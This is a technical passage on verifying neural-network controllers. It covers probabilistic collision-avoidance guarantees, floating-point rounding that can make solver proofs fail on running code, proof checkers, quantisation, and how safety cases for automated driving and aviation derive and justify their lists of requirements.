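A probabilistic guarantee can also come from the environment model. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) examines networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advisories. The networks receive the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, so there is no perception error. The randomness is in how the aircraft respond.

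In the model, the intruder accelerates up or down at an eighth of gravity or keeps its vertical speed, with equal probability each second. After an advisory to climb or descend, the ownship responds one second late. It accelerates in the advised direction with 80% probability and in the opposite direction with 20% probability.

As in the HorizontalCAS proof, they use a neural solver to find every advisory possible in each cell of the input space. They then calculate an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision from each cell, working back from the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation:

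Pr(cell) = the largest value, over the possible advisories, of the sum of pᵢ × Pr(worst cell that outcome i can reach)

Suppose an advisory has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells they can reach have collision probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. The limit for that advisory is 0.005 + 0.006 + 0.02 = 0.031. If the network might give another advisory somewhere in the cell, the calculation uses the higher limit.

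With large cells, these cautious choices together raise the limit to 1, which is uninformative. Katz and colleagues therefore split cells wherever the neighbouring probabilities differed sharply. After ten days of computing, they could guarantee that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 for every encounter in the model that begins 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. For two aircraft in level flight, the limit is 0.0473.

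This guarantee holds for each starting state separately, whereas the racing car's 95% is an average over starts. It also doesn't require sampling runs, because the solver covers every input to the network. But the probabilities for the pilot and the intruder are assumptions. A collision risk of 6% would be alarming in a real system, though part of it comes from a deliberately pessimistic model of how the ownship responds.

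The model is optimistic in one respect. It draws the ownship's response independently every second, much as the confusion-matrix models of taxiing draw each error, so ten wrong responses in a row have a probability of only about one in ten million, but a pilot who misunderstood the advisory could easily accelerate the wrong way for ten seconds.

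## Verified networks in floating-point arithmetic: the proof and the running code

Most of the proofs so far treat the network N as a function on real numbers. The code in a car or an aircraft rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function, written N₃₂ here after the 32-bit numbers that such code often uses. The bridging proof covers every function that satisfies ψ, so it would cover N₃₂ if N₃₂ satisfied ψ, but the solver has proved ψ only for N.

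### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 16,777,216, which is 2^24, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

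- 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0
- 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both sums equal 1.

Every unit in a network adds up many products, and engineers seldom control the order of the additions. This order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled at once, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run.

Solvers usually ignore floating-point rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists many that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. The list includes α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, and Marabou, which checked the networks for the crosswind car and the dosing device.

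Other solvers allow for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting bounds hold for the order of addition that the solver uses, but they can miss the results of other orders. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example that amounts to 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 in the 32-bit format. A solver that adds from left to right doesn't need to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both 16,777,218. A device that starts with the large number rounds twice and gets 16,777,216, which is outside those bounds. A solver could cover every order by finding the ones that give the lowest and highest results, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard.

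### Claims that running code refuted

Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that a network's running code can violate a property that a solver has verified. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and used the solver MIPVerify to check whether small changes to an image could change each network's answer. They ran the networks with five standard routines for the same arithmetic, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor.

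Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline cases by adjusting the brightness of each image until the solver could only just verify the network's classification. They tested 32 images on each of two networks with five routines, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the verification covered but that the running network classified differently. The best routine failed in 8 of its 64 cases, and the worst, a fast graphics routine with larger rounding errors, failed in 32.

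Szász and colleagues built networks that work normally on some machines and misclassify almost everything on others. They tested eight solvers in ten configurations, nearly all using 64-bit arithmetic and most running on an ordinary processor. They also ran the networks in eight settings, using two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images.

| What triggers the bad behaviour | Settings in which it appeared | Solver configurations that missed it |
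|---|---|---|
| A precision other than the solver's | tested separately, and it appeared | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

For the precision-triggered network, MIPVerify classified 97 of 100 test images as robust, and all 97 results were wrong for a 32-bit machine. DeepPoly and DeepZ also missed the problem, although both are described as sound under floating-point arithmetic. Another network classified 98.11% of images correctly when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the same processor and library handled them one at a time.

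The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, since none of the eight settings used an order that triggers the bad behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that a solver should still detect this behaviour, because nobody can list every order a complex system might use. They also say their networks are easy to spot, because some of the weights are very large.

Murray's experiments give an idea of the risk for ordinary networks. He examined a certifier, a program that checks a network's robustness with a short calculation. The certifier does its own arithmetic exactly and has been formally proved correct. For three ordinarily trained image networks, he searched for certified test images that the running network would misjudge after changes of the usual sizes, and found none. He found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less.

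He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the real-number function stayed almost the same. Running the code now showed that 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks were false, the last being 7.9% of those issued. The certifier never examines rounding, so it cannot distinguish an altered network from an ordinary one. An engineer who trains a network in-house therefore faces less risk than one who accepts a network from an unknown source, but neither has a proof about N₃₂.

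### Which remedy removes which error

Rounding is one of several reasons a proof may not hold for the device. The solver may have a bug, converting the network to another format may change it, or the compiler may translate the code wrongly.

| Remedy | Errors it removes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs that a separate program checks | bugs and rounding in the solver | rounding in the network, conversion, compiler |
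| Proved bounds on rounding | rounding in the network | bugs in the tool, conversion, compiler |
| A margin in ψ | rounding in the network, if a proved bound justifies the margin | solver bugs, conversion, compiler |
| Verification of the network's C code | rounding in the network, conversion to C | bugs in the tool, compiler |
| Quantised networks | differences caused by the order of addition | solver bugs, conversion, compiler |

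### Proofs that a small program can check

To prove that no violation exists, a solver has to find a contradiction in every branch of its case splits. Suppose a network's output is y = 2b − a, where a and b are ReLU values, and the solver has to show that y never reaches 4. A violation would require y ≥ 4. In the branch where b's unit is inactive, b = 0 and a ≥ 0, so a violation would make 2b − a − y at most −4. But that expression equals 0 by the definition of y. A checker can confirm this contradiction with a few multiplications and additions.

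*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) extended Marabou to produce proofs that a checker can verify, and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. Marabou proved 113 properties, closing more than 1.46 million branches in total. The checker rejected the proofs for 77 of these branches, probably because of rounding in Marabou. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then confirmed Marabou's conclusion on all 77. The proofs don't cover the simplification that Marabou performs before it starts recording, so a bug there could still go unnoticed.

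The checker then has to be trustworthy, but it is much smaller than the solver and therefore easier to verify (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker in Imandra, which calculates exactly and can prove theorems about the checker's code. They proved that the checker is right whenever it accepts a contradiction in a branch, and that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility. They have not yet combined these results into a proof that the whole checker is correct.

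Checking proofs with exact arithmetic takes much longer. On 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot, Marabou's original checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Proof size is another obstacle because it depends heavily on the number of case splits, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

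A proof of ψ(N) is about real numbers even if it has been checked, and Murray's false certificates came from an exact, formally verified certifier.

### Bounds on the rounding itself

Numerical analysts have long had a bound on rounding error that holds for every order of addition. For n numbers in the 32-bit format, the error in the sum is at most about (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For the first sum in this section, the bound is 2 × 2^−24 × 33,554,433, or about 4, and the actual error is 1. A network is vulnerable when it adds large numbers that nearly cancel, because the bound depends on their absolute values and can be large relative to the result.

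Murray builds on bounds of this kind. The certifier he started from uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. If the input moves by at most ε, the lead of the top score over any other shrinks by at most L × ε, so the answer is safe when the lead is larger than that. No such constant exists for N₃₂, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for N and adds a separate term:

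lead > L × ε + E

E is an upper bound on the effect of rounding at the original input and at every input within ε of it. In a hypothetical example where the lead is 0.5 and L × ε is 0.36, the certificate holds as long as E is below 0.14.

The new certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found. It takes milliseconds per input. The widest network he tested has five hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 4.2 million weights. The share of inputs certified fell only modestly on five of the six main networks. For handwritten digits, it fell from 95.7% to 95.5%. For the colour photographs, it fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, but comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself raised the share to 33.0%. The method certifies no inputs under 16-bit arithmetic.

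ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for 32-bit rounding, did much worse in its 32-bit mode. On four of the five image networks, it verified at most 0.02% of the images.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The theory also assumes that the processor rounds each operation separately, which excludes processors that fuse several operations into one. Like other robustness proofs, the certificates cover only small changes to single inputs.

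### A margin in the network property

A bound on rounding error would be easy to use in the crosswind car's proof, which needs the network's output to stay within 1.25 of y − 2x. Suppose someone proves that N₃₂ never differs from N by more than 0.001 for readings up to 3.25, including any rounding when the software rescales the readings. If Marabou then proves ψ for N with 1.249 in place of 1.25, N₃₂ satisfies the original ψ, and the bridging proof applies unchanged. That proof allows a different deviation at every step, so it holds even if the code gives slightly different outputs for the same readings.

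The 0.001 has to come from a proof. Jia and Rinard warn against assuming that a network verified for changes of up to 0.1 is safe for changes of up to 0.09999, because an unusual network can have much larger errors. In their experiments, rounding overturned leads of up to 0.00032 in the network's scores. That figure is a useful guide to ordinary networks, but other networks could exceed it.

Collision-avoidance networks need a different kind of margin, because the software picks the advisory with the lowest score. If "strong left" and "strong right" have almost equal scores, a rounding error can reverse the turn. When each score can be off by up to η, a solver should treat every advisory within 2η of the lowest score as possible. The safety proof for HorizontalCAS lists the possible advisories in each cell, so some of its lists would grow and it might need new calculations.

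### Verifying the code

Another approach is to translate the network into C, a programming language common in embedded devices, and verify the resulting program, including its floating-point operations. This also removes the risk of a mistake in the translation, provided the device runs the same program.

General-purpose software verifiers struggle with such programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 programs. None correctly proved more than 76 programs safe, and most verdicts were inconclusive. One verifier, PeSCo, declared between 10 and 27 unsafe programs safe, depending on how it handled mathematical functions. According to Murray, the largest network in the set has 170,000 parameters, fewer than any of the main networks in his own tests.

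A compiler still has to turn the C program into machine code. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like its input, could cover that step on an ordinary processor. It doesn't produce code for graphics processors, where many of the problems with the order of addition arise.

### Networks that calculate in whole numbers

A quantised network restricts its weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so a device can do most of the arithmetic in whole numbers. Whole-number addition is exact as long as every sum fits in the format, so the order of addition does not affect the result.

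Jia and Rinard describe a form of quantization that works even on floating-point hardware. If every value is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. When the hardware's total error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum. All machines within that error limit then compute the same function, and the solver can analyze exactly that function.

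Quantising a network after verification changes its function again, so the proof has to be about the quantised network. That network's output changes in steps, which doesn't suit solvers built for functions made of straight-line pieces. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies how hard the verification problem is in principle. Fixed-point arithmetic, which is whole-number arithmetic with a fixed scale, is simpler to analyse because each digit of a sum depends only on the digits in the same place and a carry. Floating-point numbers must be aligned before they are added, like decimals with their points in different columns. For floating-point formats with a fixed range of exponents, the paper places the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved using memory polynomial in the input size, though they may take exponential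 time.

QNNVerifier, which was designed for quantised networks, also translates them into C. Murray notes that the software verifiers that check such translations handle only small networks.

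## Automated driving and aviation certification: where the list of assertions comes from

Each proof so far begins with an assertion that somebody chose, such as "the car stays on the road" or "the drug concentration never exceeds the limit". The completeness premise, that satisfying every assertion on the list makes a system safe, depends on those choices. In driving and aviation, engineers draw up the list from accident records, systematic searches for ways a system could do harm, and reviews by people who look for what is missing.

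### One requirement, from accident figures to components

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, derive requirements for the parts of an automated car from one hazard, the car hitting a pedestrian. They begin with a risk norm, the shortest acceptable average time between collisions, which they base on Swedish injury records and an estimate of total hours driven. The norm is stricter for faster impacts. They then assume how often a pedestrian appears in the road, such as once every 1,000 hours on an urban road with a speed of 50 km/h. Dividing this interval by the norm gives the highest acceptable probability of a collision per encounter. The last column below gives this probability for the 50 km/h road.

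| Impact speed (km/h) | Risk norm (hours between collisions) | Acceptable probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 to 20 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 to 30 | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30 to 40 | 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Over 40 | 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The system assertion Φ is that the car never hits a pedestrian. Krook and colleagues break it down into four conditions:

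- **Sensing:** if a pedestrian is within sensor range, the car overestimates the pedestrian's position along the road by at most ε, and a pedestrian ahead of the car always appears ahead.
- **Planning:** whenever the situation isn't safe, the car requests full braking. A situation can count as unsafe if some acceleration the car might choose now would make it impossible to stop in time later.
- **Acting:** the actual acceleration exceeds the requested one by at most δ.
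- **Surroundings:** the car never moves backwards, and the pedestrian's sideways speed is between 0 and 10 (the paper gives no unit).

A formal bridging proof then has to show that a car which meets all four conditions never hits a pedestrian. If a neural network did the planning, the planning condition would be its ψ, and the surroundings condition would belong to W. Krook and colleagues assume such a proof for this example, rather than carrying it out, to show where it fits in a safety case.

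### Where the proof sits in the safety case

They draw the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a goal into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. One goal is the claim that the four conditions rule out a collision, and the formal proof is the only evidence for it.

Without a proof, engineers would have to rely on reviewing the breakdown and testing the complete car. Both can easily miss a gap, because a bad decision may do no harm until much later. If a car decides to drive past a pedestrian who is too close to the road, nothing goes wrong unless the pedestrian steps out several seconds later, when it is too late to brake. Even with a proof, Krook and colleagues expect some tests of the complete car, but fewer.

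The proof shows that collisions never happen under the four conditions, whereas the risk norm allows some. Each component is therefore given a probability with which it may violate its condition. If these probabilities add up to at most 0.01, the probability of a collision is also at most 0.01, by the same union bound as in the racing-car argument. Each component can then be tested separately. For instance, recorded sensor data stay useful after the planner changes, as long as the recorded pedestrians behave as the surroundings condition assumes.

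However, a total of 0.01 is enough only for the first row of the table. When a component violates its condition, the proof doesn't limit the speed of an impact, which could be over 40 km/h. So either the total must be at most one in a million, or engineers must prove a separate assertion for each range of speeds. A proof that no impact exceeds 40 km/h could allow larger sensor errors, which should occur less often. Krook and colleagues say the other rows have analogous arguments but don't work them out.

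They also offer no evidence for the surroundings condition. They label it an assumption and say someone must validate it for the roads where the car will drive. Taken literally, the condition excludes a pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back, because their sideways speed would become negative.

Injury records are also a limited starting point, because they show what goes wrong when people drive and can't reveal a kind of accident that only automated cars have. Krook and colleagues similarly point out that studies predicting how many accidents automation will prevent don't cover situations that human drivers already handle safely.

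### Searching for hazards

Engineers therefore also search for hazards directly, in a process called hazard analysis. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), applies this process to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. Each of the aircraft's three cameras has its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The flight management system compares the three pairs of estimates and steers through the autopilot.

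The analysts list everything the system does. For each function and each phase of flight, they ask what would happen if the function stopped or went wrong without anyone noticing. They then grade the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. Here, both the loss of steering and incorrect steering during landing are catastrophic, the most severe grade.

Next they look for lower-level causes. Incorrect steering can come from misleading estimates, which the network can produce when an image is slightly tilted or noisy. Loss of steering can occur when an input filter rejects unfamiliar images, for example after a camera is recalibrated, and leaves the network without input.

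Working through functions and phases in order makes omissions less likely, but analysts still have to think of the causes, and they may leave a function off the list. Paul and colleagues state that their list of failures isn't exhaustive. They add in a footnote that, for non-deterministic systems in real-world environments, it is hard to prove mathematically that analysts have found every failure condition.

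The requirements they derive have a gap of this kind. Two of them say that the system and its network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but none covers the distance from the centreline, although the steering needs both. A network that got the angle right and the distance wrong would satisfy those two requirements. The list has only four requirements, given as examples, but the gap is still easy to overlook.

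A hazard can also arise when nothing has broken. No network is right about every image, so Paul and colleagues count a wrong answer to an ordinary image as a failure condition if it can lead to harm. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from the limits of a system that works as designed, such as a camera that produces poor images in low sun. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers can redesign the system for the known hazardous scenarios or restrict where it operates. To reduce the unknown ones, they have to search for them, for instance by driving in varied conditions. A long search that finds nothing new suggests that few hazardous scenarios remain, but it can't show that none do.

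The result of the analysis also depends on who does it. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that several groups have analysed what a driverless train's perception system must achieve, with partly different results. One of the typical goals it lists is that the train must avoid unjustified emergency braking. This goal excludes a train that never moves, the railway counterpart of the dosing network that never gives a drug.

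### What a missing hazard does to confidence

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the case for a system into four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer wants, including the harm to avoid.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation meets the specification, given the assumptions.

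The proofs in this field concern the last two claims. The completeness premise belongs to the first claim, and the accuracy of W to the second. Aviation's record suggests that these earlier claims deserve more attention than they get. Rushby reported in 2017 that no aircraft accident or serious incident had been traced to a flaw in software development, though flawed requirements were implicated in some.

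In Rushby's terms, a system has a fault if any of the four claims is false, so a hazard missing from the list is a fault. Let p be the probability that the system has no fault, and q the probability that a faulty system fails on any one flight. If flights are independent, the probability of completing n flights without a failure is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose that p, the probability that a system has no fault, is 0.9, and that a faulty system fails on average once in a million flights. The probability of no failure is then about 99% over 100,000 flights and about 90% over 100 million. It never falls below p, however many flights there are, so a high p makes failure unlikely even across a very large fleet. But if regulators approved ten types of aircraft with p = 0.9 each, they should expect one to have a fault.

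Test flights provide only limited evidence of safety. Rushby suggests that there might be about 1,000 of them, while a successful type of aircraft may make 100 million flights or more. On this account, the first approval needs to justify only about six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

Failure-free operation is useful evidence here because it exposes the complete system to real-world conditions, including hazards that nobody listed. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) combines this evidence with formal verification. Proofs and other development work provide some initial confidence in a network, and a conservative statistical calculation then uses operating data to raise that confidence. The calculation assumes that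 conditions of use stay the same, which the paper identifies as a major challenge.

Their argument also depends on a list of safety-related properties. The top step of the argument is that the network is safe because it has all of them. They propose a requirements-writing method for finding these properties, work out the argument for only one, reliability, and expect the list to grow as new requirements emerge.

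### Assurance 2.0

A safety case can show exactly where it relies on a list being complete, even if nobody can prove that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to do this. They want every step of the finished argument to be deductive wherever possible, so the premise that a hazard list is complete must appear as a "side claim" with its own evidence.

While a safety case is unfinished, engineers may not know what a step in the argument still lacks. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a side claim that something is missing and leaving it unsupported by evidence, so that the gap stays visible until someone fills it.

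They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is close to 0 for useless evidence and 1 for conclusive evidence. Suppose the claim is that a hazard list is complete, and the evidence is that a new team of reviewers found nothing to add. If the list is complete, the team is certain to find nothing. If it is incomplete, assume the team would still find nothing half the time. The measure is then (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.33. For a more thorough team that would miss the gap only one time in ten, it is about 0.82. It reaches 1 only if the team could not overlook a missing hazard. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades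 such as "low" and "high". But the calculation shows why a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless somebody knows how good the search was.

The method also requires a search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can contradict a claim or show that the evidence doesn't support it, for example because the tests were run on an older version of the software. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong objection to succeed. These steps are meant to counteract confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass.

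Some doubts always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case only if its authors have written them down, examined them and made a deliberate decision about each. Rushby calls the standard indefeasibility, meaning that the authors have considered everything so thoroughly that no new information would change their conclusion or, more realistically, that they can't imagine any that would. So completeness still depends on what people can imagine, although reviewers with different viewpoints can imagine more than the authors can alone.

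Small doubts add up in a long argument. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each of those claims. With 20 claims at 99% each, confidence in the conclusion is 82%, and at 95% each it is 36%. More elaborate calculations may not be reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and got implausible results from all of them by slightly altering the original examples.

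### Whether to formalise the whole argument

Since each step is supposed to be deductive, engineers could write the whole safety case in formal logic and have a computer check it. They can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification, but Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, finds it unclear whether formalising a safety argument would improve it, or whether any improvement would justify the cost. Formalising it might even do harm by limiting its readers to people who understand formal logic.

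This objection is especially strong for the completeness premise, "these are all the hazards". A hazard analyst, a test pilot or a nurse may know of a hazard missing from the list, and many such people can't read formal logic. A computer could confirm the undisputed step, that "safe" follows from this premise and "all hazards handled", but writing the completeness premise in symbols adds no evidence that it is true.

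Bloomfield and Rushby's approach avoids much of this problem. They keep the argument in ordinary language and treat it as an approximation to a valid proof, with premises that are plausible rather than certain, so anyone who knows the system can challenge a premise. Rushby also favors deductive steps because real safety cases are too large for one person to grasp as a whole, and a reviewer can check such steps one at a time. For each step, the reviewer asks whether the claim above must be true if all the claims below it are.

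Graydon's objection doesn't apply to the proof in the pedestrian example, because the argument around the proof is an informal diagram. The formal proof covers only distances, speeds and braking, where errors are hard for people to spot and machines can check every step.

### Two patterns for systems with neural networks

*Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) provides two templates for this combination of formal evidence and informal argument. Both support a claim about the real system by arguing that the claim holds in a mathematical model that includes the network, and that the model matches the real system. They differ in how they show that the claim holds in the model.

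The **modular pattern** follows the two-part schema, with one claim for ψ and another for the bridging step. The **holistic pattern** analyses the network and the model together, so it doesn't require finding a suitable ψ.

Kaur and colleagues illustrate the holistic pattern with the small lidar car that Ivanov's group drove through a hallway. A verification tool supports the claim that the modelled car never hits a wall. The claim that the model is accurate has weaker support. The equations of motion are known to suit cars with front-wheel steering at low speeds, but the lidar model assumes noiseless readings, and the real car's readings were noisy in a hallway with shiny surfaces. The safety case includes a claim about the lidar model but lacks the evidence to support it.

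The example for the modular pattern is an emergency braking system that approaches a stationary car on a desert highway. A network has to recognise the car at distances over 30 metres, and radar takes over at shorter range. The property ψ is that the network never misclassifies the stationary car. The images have 1,000 by 600 pixels, too many for a proof, so the evidence comes from tools that search for counterexamples. A search that finds none gives inductive support, even though the pattern has the form of a deduction. The argument includes no evidence for the claim that the simplified version of the network used in the search would reveal every misclassification the real one can make. Kaur and colleagues say they use the examples only as illustrations and aren't trying to convince anyone that the two systems are safe.

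The safety argument is about the behaviour of the whole system partly because nobody can easily produce a provably exhaustive list of requirements for a network. A few assertions about collisions can replace a long list of network properties, such as the ten for ACAS Xu. But each pattern handles one system assertion at a time, so someone still has to show that the list of system assertions is complete.

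### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Standards for aircraft software traditionally specify the evidence developers must produce. DO-178C, the main standard, has 71 objectives for the most critical software. According to Rushby, committees chose these objectives, and nobody has a good explanation of why they work.

Some of them don't suit neural networks. Thomas and Conrad explain that developers of conventional software can trace each line of code to the requirement it serves, but no one can do this for a network's weights. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. A network's code is so simple in structure that a single random input can run most of it, so this measure reveals almost nothing about how the network behaves.

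Paul and colleagues work with an alternative, the Overarching Properties. A product is acceptable if its developers can show that it has three properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

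For each property, Paul and colleagues write an argument with a short list of premises, and developers must supply evidence for every premise. The choice of method is left open, so a solver's proof could be evidence for correctness if the requirement were precise enough to prove. "Compute the angle" is not, because it sets no limit on the error. Another of their requirements concerns the training data, so a solver couldn't check it against the network.

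Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify the parts of it that the requirements don't call for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue from failures instead of parts. If the developers have identified every way the network could contribute to unacceptable harm, and a requirement deals with each one, then the network has no unacceptable effect. The conclusion follows, but the first premise is another form of the completeness premise, and their own footnote describes it as hard to prove.

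The runway system shows how this premise can fail. No requirement on a network can prevent every wrong answer, so Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure when the estimates from all three cameras disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check doesn't catch a wrong answer on which the networks agree. The network they consider had a combined squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions, so three copies could well make similar mistakes on a dark runway. Zhao and colleagues warn that, in general, an input that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for its backup too. An announcement may also be of little use in the version of the system without a human supervisor. Paul and colleagues describe the three cameras as a simple example of a safeguard, and a real design would need more.

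### What regulators accept

Regulators already accept safety cases as a format. Kaur and colleagues noted in 2020 that the US Food and Drug Administration uses them for insulin pumps and the FAA for aviation systems. Regulators accept formal methods in a narrower role. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, lists formal methods for designing software. But Krook and colleagues point out that its 2018 edition makes no recommendation about using them on systems with feedback, such as a car and the road around it.

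At the beginning of 2025, there was no universally accepted set of rules for safety-critical machine learning in railways or any other industry, according to Thomas and Conrad. The car industry had gone furthest with ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on errors in AI components. The planned aviation standard, ED-324, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by early January 2025. The railway software standard mentions AI but gives no guidance on how to approve it.

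In July 2026, Paul and colleagues wrote that the FAA and NASA were considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for another way to approve software that existing standards can't cover. They propose a hybrid, in which developers use the three properties for the neural network and can keep the established standards for everything around it. This fits the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, which favours existing standards wherever they work. But the report states that it is not FAA policy, and Paul and colleagues say that several challenging questions must be answered before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments, including how to test whether a dataset represents the conditions in which an aircraft will fly.

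## Joining the proofs: what the cases share, where they differ and what must be assumed

A claim about a whole system depends on the system's sensor, surroundings and network, the code that runs, and the list of assertions. The cases treat these five very differently.

| Case | Sensor | Surroundings | Network | Running code | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a crosswind | error limit assumed | wind limit assumed | ψ proved | not covered | one, proved |
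| Drug-dosing device | perfect readings assumed | fixed patient constants assumed | ψ proved | not covered | one, proved |
| ACAS Xu prototype | perfect readings assumed | straight-flying intruder assumed | most of ten properties proved | networks run to confirm collisions | one, refuted |
| HorizontalCAS | perfect readings assumed | straight-flying intruder and fixed speeds assumed | possible advisories proved for every cell | not covered | one, proved |
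| Vertical advisories | perfect readings assumed | straight-flying intruder and prompt pilot assumed | ψ proved for two networks of eight | not covered | one, proved for any network that satisfies ψ |
| Camera-guided taxiing | error rates measured | motion without drift assumed | measured together with the camera | included in the measurements | two, with estimated probabilities |
| Camera-guided braking | camera model assumed, likeness measured | equations of motion assumed | proved together with the camera model | not covered | one, proved for up to 65% of starts |
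| Lidar racing car | error bound measured, at 95% | track and equations of motion assumed | measured together with the lidar | included in the measurements | one, with at least 95% probability |
| Pedestrian safety case | error limit with an allowed failure rate | pedestrian's movement assumed | none examined | tests proposed | one, bridging proof assumed |

None of the cases includes a proof about a real sensor, and all of them assume something about the surroundings. The proofs concern networks and models because people have complete descriptions of both, a network as a file of numbers and a model as a set of equations, whereas nobody has a complete description of a crosswind or a wet taxiway.

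The kind of input largely determines the rest of the row. When a network receives a few numbers, researchers prove ψ over a range of inputs and assume that the numbers are right or nearly right. When it receives images or lidar scans, they have to model the sensor, or measure the sensor and network together. Measuring gives a weaker result, but the measured errors already include the effects of rounding on the machine that ran the network.

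Each case covers only one or two assertions. A safety argument for a car on a public road needs many more, and even flawless proofs may not together establish a claim about the whole car.

### One network, one set of software, one model of the world

If solvers have proved ψ₁(N) and ψ₂(N) for the same fixed network N, then N satisfies both properties. Proofs about different networks don't combine this way. If one dosing network never gives too much and another never gives too little, it doesn't follow that either network avoids both errors.

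Retraining can change every weight, so it voids all the proofs about the network, including those unrelated to the reason for retraining. An engineer who retrains a car's network to brake earlier must also prove the steering property again. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* builds this rule into a release process for AI models. Each safety assertion includes a cryptographic hash of the model it describes, which works like Vehicle's fingerprint of a network file.

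The bridging proofs must also share one W. The crosswind proof models only sideways positions, and the cruise-control proof models only the gap to the car ahead. Each theorem is true in its own model, but together they prove nothing about a car that has to both steer and keep its distance. Someone would have to write a model that includes both kinds of motion and prove both theorems again in it.

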